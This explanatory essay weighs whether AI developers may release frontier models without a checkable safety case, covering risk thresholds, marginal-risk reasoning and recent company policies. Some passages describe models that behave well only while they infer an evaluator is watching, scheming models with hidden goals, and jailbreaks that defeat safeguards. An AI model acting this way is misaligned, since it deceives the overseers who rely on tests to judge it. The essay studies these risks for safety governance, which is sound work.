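# Whether AI developers should withhold models whose safety they cannot justify

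## What a safety case is, and the two questions it raises

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Once a company has trained one, its board or safety committee has to decide whether to release it, usually with incomplete evidence. Some test results are reassuring, others are not, and a few tests have not finished.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company does this when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. Unease had also spread among the people who build such systems. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described a fast-widening gap between what the models can do and how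 far people can control them. According to Business Standard's summary of the Axios report, *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, some researchers want to restrict access to the strongest models, and others doubt that training should continue until safety methods improve. Staff worry doesn't measure risk, but the leaders of OpenAI and of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, take it seriously enough to cite their own pauses in testing and release when they call for stricter rules, Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

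Operators of nuclear plants and railways have faced decisions of this kind for decades, and many use safety cases to make them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure: the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision. The developer has to explain why the results add up to an acceptable risk, so a set of test results or a checklist of good practices does not qualify by itself. Everyone involved assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so missing evidence counts against release.

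### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public through a website. One danger is that the model could help a person with no scientific training build a weapon capable of killing many people.

The **top-level claim** is the statement that the whole case must establish. "The model gives a novice no meaningful help" is too loose, because nobody can check it without knowing how much help is meaningful and over what period. So the developer claims instead that, during the first year of public access and with the company's filters on, the probability that the model enables such an attack stays below one in 10,000. The choice of limit matters a great deal. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. *Safety Cases*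 (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 per cent over the deployment period as an example limit for catastrophe. Neither group proposes its figure as a standard, but for a one-year deployment the two differ by a factor of ten thousand.

The **argument** connects the claim to the evidence. Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four families. A developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it behaves reliably even though it could do the harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The weapon example suits an inability argument, which runs roughly as follows:

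1. A red team, a group of testers who think like attackers, lists the ways in which a novice could use the model to get the weapon.
2. The testers devise stand-in tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry a novice along any of those routes.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after the developer has trained it further on worked examples of them.
4. Extra training of this kind reliably brings out a skill if the model has it.
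5. The model will go on failing the tasks as it changes over the year.
6. The testers are about as inventive as the real users will be.

Each step needs its own evidence, which varies in quality. Test scores support the third step directly. For the sixth, the developer can show who the testers were and how long they worked, but the conclusion is still a judgement. Clymer and colleagues single out this step as hard to defend, because users can make a model more capable by wrapping it in additional software ("scaffolding"), and no red team will find the best scaffolding before users do.

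A **defeater** is a fact or a doubt that breaks a step in the case unless it is answered. Suppose that two weeks after the tests, a hobbyist publishes a program that lets the model manage long projects, and the model now passes a third of the stand-in tasks. That fact breaks the third step. Or suppose a reviewer notices that the red team had no chemist. This is only a doubt, but it applies to both the first step and the sixth. The developer can answer a defeater by repeating the tests or hiring a chemist, or it can make a narrower claim, such as that the model is safe to release to vetted customers only. If it can do neither, strong evidence for the other steps does not help, because the argument needs all of them.

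The people who write a safety case are not the best people to look for reasons its argument might fail. Clymer and colleagues therefore want outside experts to write an opposing "risk case", an idea they take from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft. Safety engineers have doubts about adopting this idea. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the method.

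**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. In the example it may be as high as just under one in 10,000 a year, and somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable. British regulators ask operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must adopt each further safety measure unless it can show that the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a Health and Safety Executive (HSE) guide for its own staff, gives two extreme cases. Spending a million pounds to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. A developer can meet a fixed limit and still fail the ALARP test. The one in the example might keep the risk below one in 10,000 but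 leave out a cheap filter that would halve it. Some risk remains under either standard, and HSE warns its staff that only stopping the activity would remove it entirely.

### Kinds of deployment

The words "in a stated setting" matter because developers deploy models in very different ways. Deployment is internal when only the company's staff use the model, limited when chosen customers do, and general when the public does. A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. "Release" here means any deployment outside the company.

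A safety case for one kind of deployment does not carry over to another. In the weapon example, the company's filters run on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without those filters, and any argument that depended on them fails. An inability argument could survive, since it concerns what the model can do without restrictions. OpenAI divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Internal deployment is the least visible of these stages to outsiders. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, yet far less is known about how companies decide to do this than about how they decide on release.

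### From nuclear plants to AI

The safety case began in the British nuclear industry. After the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced a licensing scheme and a duty to produce a safety case. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice from there through several other industries. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that under the 1965 Act a plant needs a licence to operate, and that an adequate safety case is a standard condition of the licence. In all the British schemes it describes, the regulator may prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings, so withholding was part of the method from early on.

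Accidents drove much of the spread of safety cases. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and Britain then made safety cases compulsory for its offshore industry. Rail followed in 1994, after a fatal fire at King's Cross station and a train collision at Clapham, while the government was breaking up and selling the national railway. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its equipment purchases in 1996. Medicine has adopted them less widely. The National Health Service in England asks for them for health software. In 2014, after more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps in five years, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that brought a version of them to the pumps.

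Safety cases are common for air traffic services, but aircraft certification does not require them, and aircraft still have an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation built on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because writing down the reasoning for safety seemed plainly better than leaving it unspoken. Safety cases also suited fast-changing technology, because a regulator could set the goal and let the operator show how it had met it, instead of writing detailed technical rules that might soon be out of date. This second advantage explains much of their appeal for AI.

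Work on safety cases for frontier models grew rapidly in 2024, with papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, and a research programme at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies, according to Feakins and colleagues. They add that older industries begin a safety case with the first design and maintain it until the system is retired, while most AI work focuses on deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, addresses an earlier stage. It says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or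 nuclear power will be hard. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

### Conviction, confidence and justification

Debates about release often confuse a developer's conviction, confidence and justification. Conviction is a belief that a person or institution holds firmly, however strong or weak the evidence. Confidence here means a probability that someone is prepared to state. Justification means reasons and evidence that a competent person who does not share the developer's outlook could check.

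Any one of these can occur without the other two. In the weapon example, the company's founder may be convinced that the model is harmless because she trusts the people who built it, yet have no probability to offer and no reasons beyond that trust. A veteran tester may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 3,000 and have a good record with such estimates, yet feel no certainty either way and be unable to explain how he reached the figure. A safety engineer may write an argument in which an outsider can check every step, yet attach no overall probability to it and still feel uneasy.

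OpenAI writes that its new requirements give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". "Greater confidence" could mean a firmer belief, a lower estimate of the risk or a better argument, and only a better argument would give outsiders something to check.

*High confidence* has a stricter meaning here. The developer must have shown that the probability of unacceptable harm is below a limit set in advance, even after accounting for the uncertainty in its estimate. Suppose the developer's best estimate in the example is one in 50,000, which is below the limit of one in 10,000, but the evidence is thin and the plausible range runs from one in a million to one in 2,000. The top of that range is five times the limit, so the developer does not have high confidence, although it may well be right that the model is safe enough.

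### The two questions

The *requirement to justify* is the rule that a developer may not release a model until it has justified the release with high confidence. One question is whether this rule is right. The other is whether strong institutional conviction, in the model or in the company's mission, can excuse a developer from it. These questions are separate. Someone might accept certain releases without a full justification, for instance because a rival already offers an equally capable model, and still deny that the developer's conviction is relevant.

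People have taken three positions on these questions. The strictest is that a developer may release a model only with a justification that others can check. The second is that a developer may release a model if doing so adds little risk beyond what would exist if the developer held it back. This added risk is called marginal risk. The third is that a developer with a strong enough conviction about its model or its mission may release the model on that basis, without first having to satisfy anyone who does not share the conviction.

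## The view that no model should be released without a checkable justification

The strictest position places the burden of proof on the developer. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that a company building high-risk AI should have to present evidence that it keeps certain risks below limits set by a regulator. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. They point out that other industries already work this way. A nuclear reactor design in the United States must have an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, and makers of infant cribs often have to supply evidence of safety.

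Supporters of this position accept some risk and would apply the rule only to advanced systems. Wasil and colleagues confine it to those that could harm whole societies. Buhl and colleagues hold that companies should not deploy "sufficiently advanced" systems until someone can produce an adequate safety case for them. They concede that a developer could in theory have good reasons for confidence that it cannot write down or communicate, but they find this hard to imagine in practice.

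Somebody has to bear the burden of proof, because a board must decide even when the evidence is inconclusive. If critics bear it, the model is released unless they can show that it is dangerous, though its developer knows the system far better than they do. Buhl and colleagues count this imbalance as a reason to leave the work to developers, who have more information and have it earlier. Some of that information is hard to pass on even to a regulator with the right to ask for it. The leading companies also cannot easily dismiss the danger as fanciful. Wasil and colleagues point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

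### Imposing risk on people who did not agree to it

A company that releases a frontier model risks other people's lives. Some of them are customers who accepted its terms of service, but an attack that the model makes possible could also kill people who never used it.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right that others not expose us to a risk of harm. The right is "prima facie", meaning it holds unless something overrides it, and the difficulty is saying what can override it. Professional risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total harms. Hansson objects that this lets a benefit to one person justify endangering another. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear all the health risk and receive little of the money. Yet if a risk were acceptable only when the exposed person gained more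 than she risked, any resident could stop all car traffic in Stockholm, since strangers' driving endangers her without benefiting her. Requiring everyone's actual consent would have the same result, because each person could veto what others do.

Hansson proposes a position between these extremes, in which others may put a person at risk only as part of a fair system of shared risks that leaves her better off. She accepts the risk from other people's cars because they accept the risk from hers, and she accepts the factory near her home because someone else lives near the one that makes the things she buys. She can also insist on a fair share of the benefits. So whoever imposes the risk must justify exposing her in particular, and can't do so just by showing that the total benefits outweigh the total risks.

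A developer would find this requirement hard to meet. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could lose as much in an engineered epidemic as the company's shareholders, but she gets none of the profits. She may still benefit overall, for instance through cheaper medicines, but the developer would have to show that she does.

Hansson's rule does not settle who must be able to check the developer's reasons. The case for outside checking is that the farmer cannot inspect the model, and the company that can inspect it profits from the release. Reasons that convince only the company are therefore of little use to her, and she needs someone competent, with no stake in the answer, to have examined them. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that governments do not let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their own products, and they see less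 and less reason to make an exception for AI. They were writing in June 2025, after Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed the company's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks.

### Why an absence of known faults is not enough

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of every 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations with it have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then holds ten million conversations, the fault will appear about a thousand times. Clymer and colleagues warn that testing can miss rare inputs of this kind that later occur in use. They add that the users of a popular model may together put far more effort into getting past its safeguards than its testers did.

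Medical researchers know that a study can fail to detect a serious risk. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. That is five more cases, too few for any study of the group to distinguish from chance. As a rule of thumb, he writes, epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least about a tenth of the existing risk. For common fatal diseases, this means that a chemical could kill one in 100 exposed people without anyone noticing, although most proposed limits for a tolerable risk of death are between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

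AI tests have weaknesses. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which trivial changes to the form of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A model might therefore pass a test in one wording and fail it in another. Wasil and colleagues describe the more troubling possibility that two models could behave identically in every test, although one follows its instructions reliably and the other follows them only while it infers that an evaluator is watching. They therefore want regulators to ask for evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour.

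A good safety record is not enough to justify a release either. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, hot gas had eroded its seals on earlier flights without disaster. Wasil and colleagues quote Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission of inquiry, who said it was a mistake to be reassured by those flights when nobody fully understood the erosion. Hansson makes a similar point about an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before a heavy load crosses it, knowing that it has a 50 per cent chance of collapse. If the bridge holds, she was lucky, but most people would still say she acted wrongly. In the same way, a developer whose last five models did no great harm may still have been wrong to release them.

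Clean test results are good evidence that a model has no fault if capable people searched long enough that they would probably have found one. The developer therefore has to report what it found, how hard it looked, and how likely it was to find a fault if there was one.

Some developers may reply that scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims a new phenomenon exists, so a danger counts as unproven until someone demonstrates it. Hansson accepts this standard within science, where it keeps researchers from chasing every false lead. But he thinks it would be irrational to ignore every warning short of full scientific proof when deciding about a possible danger.

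### How low the risk must be

A simple calculation shows why the standard has to be high. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing the model now, *L* the loss if the release leads to catastrophe, and *p* the probability that it does. Assume that a catastrophe wipes out the benefit and that holding back produces neither gain nor loss. Release then brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile on average only if

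(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

which rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, the limit on the chance of catastrophic harm is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing such harm would exceed it by a factor of ten. Clymer and colleagues also use 0.1 per cent as an example limit, though they do not derive it this way.

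*B* covers only what the world gains by having the model now and not later. If the developer would hold the model back for three months, *B* is three months of benefit. That may be a small part of the model's total value, and it makes the limit stricter. At a ratio of 100,000 to one, the limit falls to about one in 100,000, the figure Wasil and colleagues use as an illustration for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. For a sudden economic shock, they suggest one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the danger disappears if the developer holds back, which may be false if a rival is about to release a similar model.

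An estimate below the limit is not enough if the reasoning behind it might be wrong. Suppose the developer's argument, if sound, puts *p* at one in 100,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and *p* is really 2 per cent. The overall probability is then about 0.2 per cent, twice the limit of 0.1 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Lowering the main estimate to one in a million would barely change this total. To meet the limit, the developer has to bring the chance of a mistake below about 5 per cent, which requires other people to check the argument for mistakes.

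Most people reason like this when the stakes are obvious. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is unloaded. He would say he knows it is empty, but if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse and cite uncertainty as the reason. The evidence is the same in both situations, but a mistake would do far more harm in the second.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) offer practical advice on applying this caution in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. One option is the high-confidence test described above, in which even the upper end of the plausible range must lie below the limit. If it does not, they say testers should collect more data. They also recommend a margin of safety. If a company would treat expert-level knowledge of weapons as its danger point, they suggest acting at about halfway to that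 level, particularly if the company plans to publish the weights. They accept that such thresholds will be "good, not perfect", because solid data are scarce.

Supporters of the strict position disagree on how much benefits should count. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify a risk in their "intolerable" class, and they want regulators to weigh benefits only for risks below it. Hansson sees no compelling reason to judge the risk of a one-time catastrophe by its average result, because there are no other cases to even it out. He accepts that averages are more reliable when there are many separate accidents. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, the government can count on saving about 100 people. The formula also adds strangers' losses to the developer's gains, as in the Swedish factory. Anyone who shares these worries will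 treat *B*/(*B* + *L*) as the most risk that could be acceptable and will want a lower limit in practice.

Somebody has to set the limit on acceptable risk before the results come in, or a developer could choose one that its model happens to meet. Levy and Perl find that the main regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, call for developers to demonstrate safety without setting a numerical limit. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

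### From the developer's draft to the decision

Buhl and colleagues want the developer to start its safety case while still planning the training run. Its staff sketch the argument they hope to make and look for steps they cannot yet support, while there is still time to remove dangerous material from the training data or add safeguards. They also specify in the draft when the case will lapse. In the group's example, the case allows for a year's worth of improvement from better prompts and add-on software, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved by more than that.

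Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer can use to justify a model's safety. An **inability** argument must hold even if someone runs the model without restrictions. A **control** argument must hold even if the model and its users do their best to get round the safeguards. A **trustworthiness** argument requires good behaviour in a wide range of tests, and reasons to expect the same in use. A **deference** argument requires AI advisers at least as reliable as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these in roughly this order as models become more powerful, so a company with a weak model may need only the first.

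People who did not write the draft then review it. They check whether the claims, if true, would establish the conclusion and whether the evidence supports each claim, and they repeat some of the tests. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of the company write, review and attack the case. Experience in other industries suggests that errors and wishful thinking persist when review is weak. Choosing reviewers is hard because an ethics board is more independent than the company's own safety team but has less time and less practical knowledge of the model. The company can also hire outsiders to examine the whole case.

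The safety case and the review then go to whoever decides, which may be senior management, the board or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues ask companies to commit not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. This alone is a weaker test than a checkable justification, since the reviewers may share the outlook of the colleagues whose work they review.

The developer has to keep checking its safety argument after release. If it predicted that the model would refuse a certain share of harmful requests, it has to measure how many the model actually refuses. It should review the argument on fixed dates and whenever someone finds a new "jailbreak", a way of getting the model to ignore its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors watch for new evidence of this kind and withdraw approval if the argument no longer holds.

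### Technologies that nobody proved safe first

One objection to this view is that it requires more of AI than anyone has required of a useful new technology. People used steam engines, electricity and cars long before anyone could show they were safe. Engineers made them safer by studying what went wrong, and a rule against using them until someone could show they were safe might have kept society from ever learning how to make them so.

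A demand for proof of perfect safety would deserve this criticism. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against all imposed risks would drastically restrict what anyone could do. He also thinks a rights-based ethics cannot treat such risks as generally unobjectionable, so the task is to work out how the right should be qualified. A risk limit is one such qualification. Regulators license nuclear plants without believing an accident is impossible.

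The history of boilers and cars is also a limited guide to preventing catastrophes. When a boiler exploded, it killed the people nearby, and engineers could study the wreckage and build a better one. Learning from accidents works when each accident is small enough for society to absorb. It is a poor plan for an event that might kill millions, because even the first one would do too much harm. Trial and error may well be the better method for ordinary software faults and many chatbot mistakes, and supporters who confine the requirement to severe risks can agree.

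Proponents who would require a safety case only for models capable of severe harm have to say which models those are, and a developer cannot know that about a new model without some of the testing that a safety case calls for. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed starting with simple safety cases, though they acknowledged that early ones would be experimental and that decision-makers should not rely heavily on them. Companies already test for dangerous abilities, so when a model clearly lacks them, the developer can write down an argument that it has so far left implicit. Under this approach, the burden becomes serious only as models near dangerous levels of ability, and it remains an open question whether developers could then meet the standard.

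### The status quo and the cost of delay

Withholding a model can also do harm. The people it would have helped did not agree to go without it. Under the strict rule, missing evidence always counts against release, no matter how bad the present situation is.

The formula can account for this complaint. If the model would speed up work on a vaccine during an epidemic, the benefit of immediate release might be as much as a fiftieth of the possible loss, which would raise the limit from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The bias towards the status quo comes from the burden of proof, because a developer that probably meets the 2 per cent limit but cannot show it still has to wait.

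Supporters can defend some of this bias on the grounds that releasing a model too late is easier to correct than releasing it too soon. A developer can end a delay, but it cannot take back published weights, as Raman and colleagues stress. Even a company that keeps the model on its own servers can only cut off access, not undo harm already done. This defence is strongest when the delay produces evidence. If a company holds a model back for a year without testing it, the delay has all the drawbacks of waiting and the company learns nothing about the danger.

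Drug approval offers a comparison for AI models. In most countries, a company must show through trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate. She did not have to prove that the drug was harmful. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed its sale.

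The same rule can cause deaths when it delays a good drug. If a medicine would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and the trials and paperwork take two years longer than necessary, 10,000 people die because of the delay. Nobody can identify them afterwards. Hansson calls such people statistical victims, and he notes that governments spend far more to save a few trapped miners than to save the same number of unidentified people through prevention, a difference he finds hard to defend. A regulator may similarly try harder to avoid approving a harmful drug, which can put a named child in the newspapers, than to avoid delaying a good one, even when the delay kills more people.

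Drug regulators have dealt with this partly by varying the evidence they require. The FDA approves some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence and requires further studies afterwards, and it lets some gravely ill patients take drugs it has not yet approved. Similarly, an AI developer could make a narrower safety case for giving vaccine researchers access to a model it is not ready to offer to the public. Clymer and colleagues also suggest borrowing from the FDA's advisory committees, in which outside experts discuss the evidence, often in public, and then vote.

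The comparison between AI models and drugs has limits. A patient has usually agreed to take a drug and bears most of the risk, while the people whom a model's misuse could kill may have had no say in its release. In this respect, an AI company has a weaker claim than a drug company to release early. Drug companies can also give a new drug to a few hundred volunteers and count the side effects, but AI developers have no equivalent trial for the worst dangers. A limited release can reveal common faults, but it provides little evidence about an event that might happen once in thousands of years of use.

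## The view that a release should be judged by the risk it adds

The limit *B*/(*B* + *L*) applies only if withholding the model removes the danger, which it often does not. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, an attacker will use that one instead, and withholding mostly deprives honest users. On the comparative view, a developer should therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what the world would face anyway.

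Suppose a group of attackers is looking for an AI model to help it build a weapon. If a company releases its new model, the group has a 2 per cent chance of using it to cause a catastrophe within a year. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, the model fails the absolute standard by a factor of twenty. But four rivals offer models that would serve the group almost as well. If the company withholds its model, the group will use one of those, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 1.95 per cent. The release adds 0.05 percentage points, half the limit, so the model passes the comparative standard.

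The company still needs strong evidence, including evidence about its rivals. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rivals will soon add safeguards that shut the group out, in which case the release would add the full 2 points. The expected addition is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.245 points, more than twice the limit. To pass, the company must be over 97 per cent sure that the group will still be able to use a rival's model, and it usually knows much less about other companies' plans than about its own model.

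The comparative standard is also easiest to meet for companies that are behind, and it is of little help to the company with the strongest model. If no rival will have an equivalent for three months, releasing now adds about a quarter of the year's 2 per cent risk, or 0.5 percentage points, which is five times the limit.

### What a developer loses by holding back

A careful company that stops developing AI may lose its influence over how others build it. Anthropic makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version of its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. If one developer stopped to make its models safer while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the developer that stopped would be less able to study safety. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

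There is some evidence that a leading company can influence the others. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and it could also support the opposite conclusion, because if rivals copied its safety policy, some of them might also copy a decision to withhold a model.

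In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", but the company's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is only weak evidence against the argument from influence, because the delay was short and a share price reflects what investors expect to earn, which may have little to do with the company's standing among researchers and lawmakers.

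A developer that withholds a model also learns less about it, because some faults show only in use. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations will probably miss the one-in-10,000 fault described earlier. If a few hundred customers hold 50,000 conversations with the model, the chance that the fault appears is over 99 per cent, and the developer can then repair it before millions of people have access. A gradual release repeats this step with increasingly large groups. Before each step, the developer decides what it will watch for and which findings would make it stop.

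OpenAI relies on this kind of learning for some dangers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, says that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with models that manipulate people, such as those that run influence campaigns. The company also treats the abilities it finds in a single round of testing as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

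A developer that waited for conclusive studies before releasing a model might never release anything. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help people with biological work, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

As with boilers and cars, learning about faults this way is acceptable only when the first few failures would be tolerable. A limited release is a reasonable way to discover that a model gives bad tax advice, but nobody should use one to find out whether the model can help start an epidemic.

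### How the comparison entered company policy

Until 2026 Anthropic's public position was close to the absolute standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. But Anthropic had already noted in the October 2024 version that it might relax its required safeguards if another developer was going ahead without adequate ones.

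Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic said its thresholds for dangerous ability had proved ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company could not provide some of the safeguards it expected later models to need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

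Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the measures on the second list "unilaterally". In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic makes the comparative reasoning explicit, writing that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

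The policy also contains promises that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
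- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

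When marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. If Anthropic has judged the industry's total risk to be high, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

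The policy does not prevent Anthropic from withholding a model on other grounds. In the notes to version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) said that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, as it did that November. It gave up its promise to do so. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company did not lower any existing safeguard. GovAI's first reaction to the change was nevertheless "rather negative".

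The commentator Zvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on it, but argues that people had relied on the earlier promises. Breaking them, he says, makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. In a second essay, Zvi describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. This matters because the comparative view works much better if rivals can believe each other's promises.

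OpenAI had allowed a similar comparison ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The April 2025 version added an exception: OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

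These conditions make the exception narrower than a general right to do whatever rivals do. OpenAI's governance framework from May 2026 states the rule in absolute terms. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. But OpenAI (2026) said when announcing that document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company was still applying the Preparedness Framework in September, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks in *Path to Astra*. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* had reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework, and put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A less careful rival can avoid that overhead, which is why companies want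 exceptions of this kind.

### Greenblatt's argument against waiting for safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that companies will probably fail to meet the absolute standard if very powerful AI arrives soon. By this he meant AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He considered whether companies could make a "high-assurance" safety case for such AI, showing that the risk is very low. He suggested a limit of a 0.25 per cent chance, over a company's lifetime, that its AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. If companies build such AI within four years, he put their chance of producing this kind of safety case below 20 per cent.

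Security is one obstacle. A company would have to protect its model's weights from the most determined efforts of the most capable states, and Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage this in four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

The other obstacle is showing that the model is not scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Greenblatt thinks there is about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would lower his own estimate of the probability of scheming to around 3 per cent. If the company could then show that its monitoring and restrictions would prevent nine in ten of the resulting catastrophes, the remaining risk would be 0.3 per cent, still above the limit. He also thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that these measures could not reduce the risk tenfold at a cost the company could bear.

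Greenblatt does not expect a company to pause if it cannot make its safety case. A pause would probably last many years, and the company would lose its place at the frontier unless its rivals paused too. In many circumstances he would not want an unusually responsible company to pause, because it could use its powerful but unproven AI to reduce the risks that other companies create.

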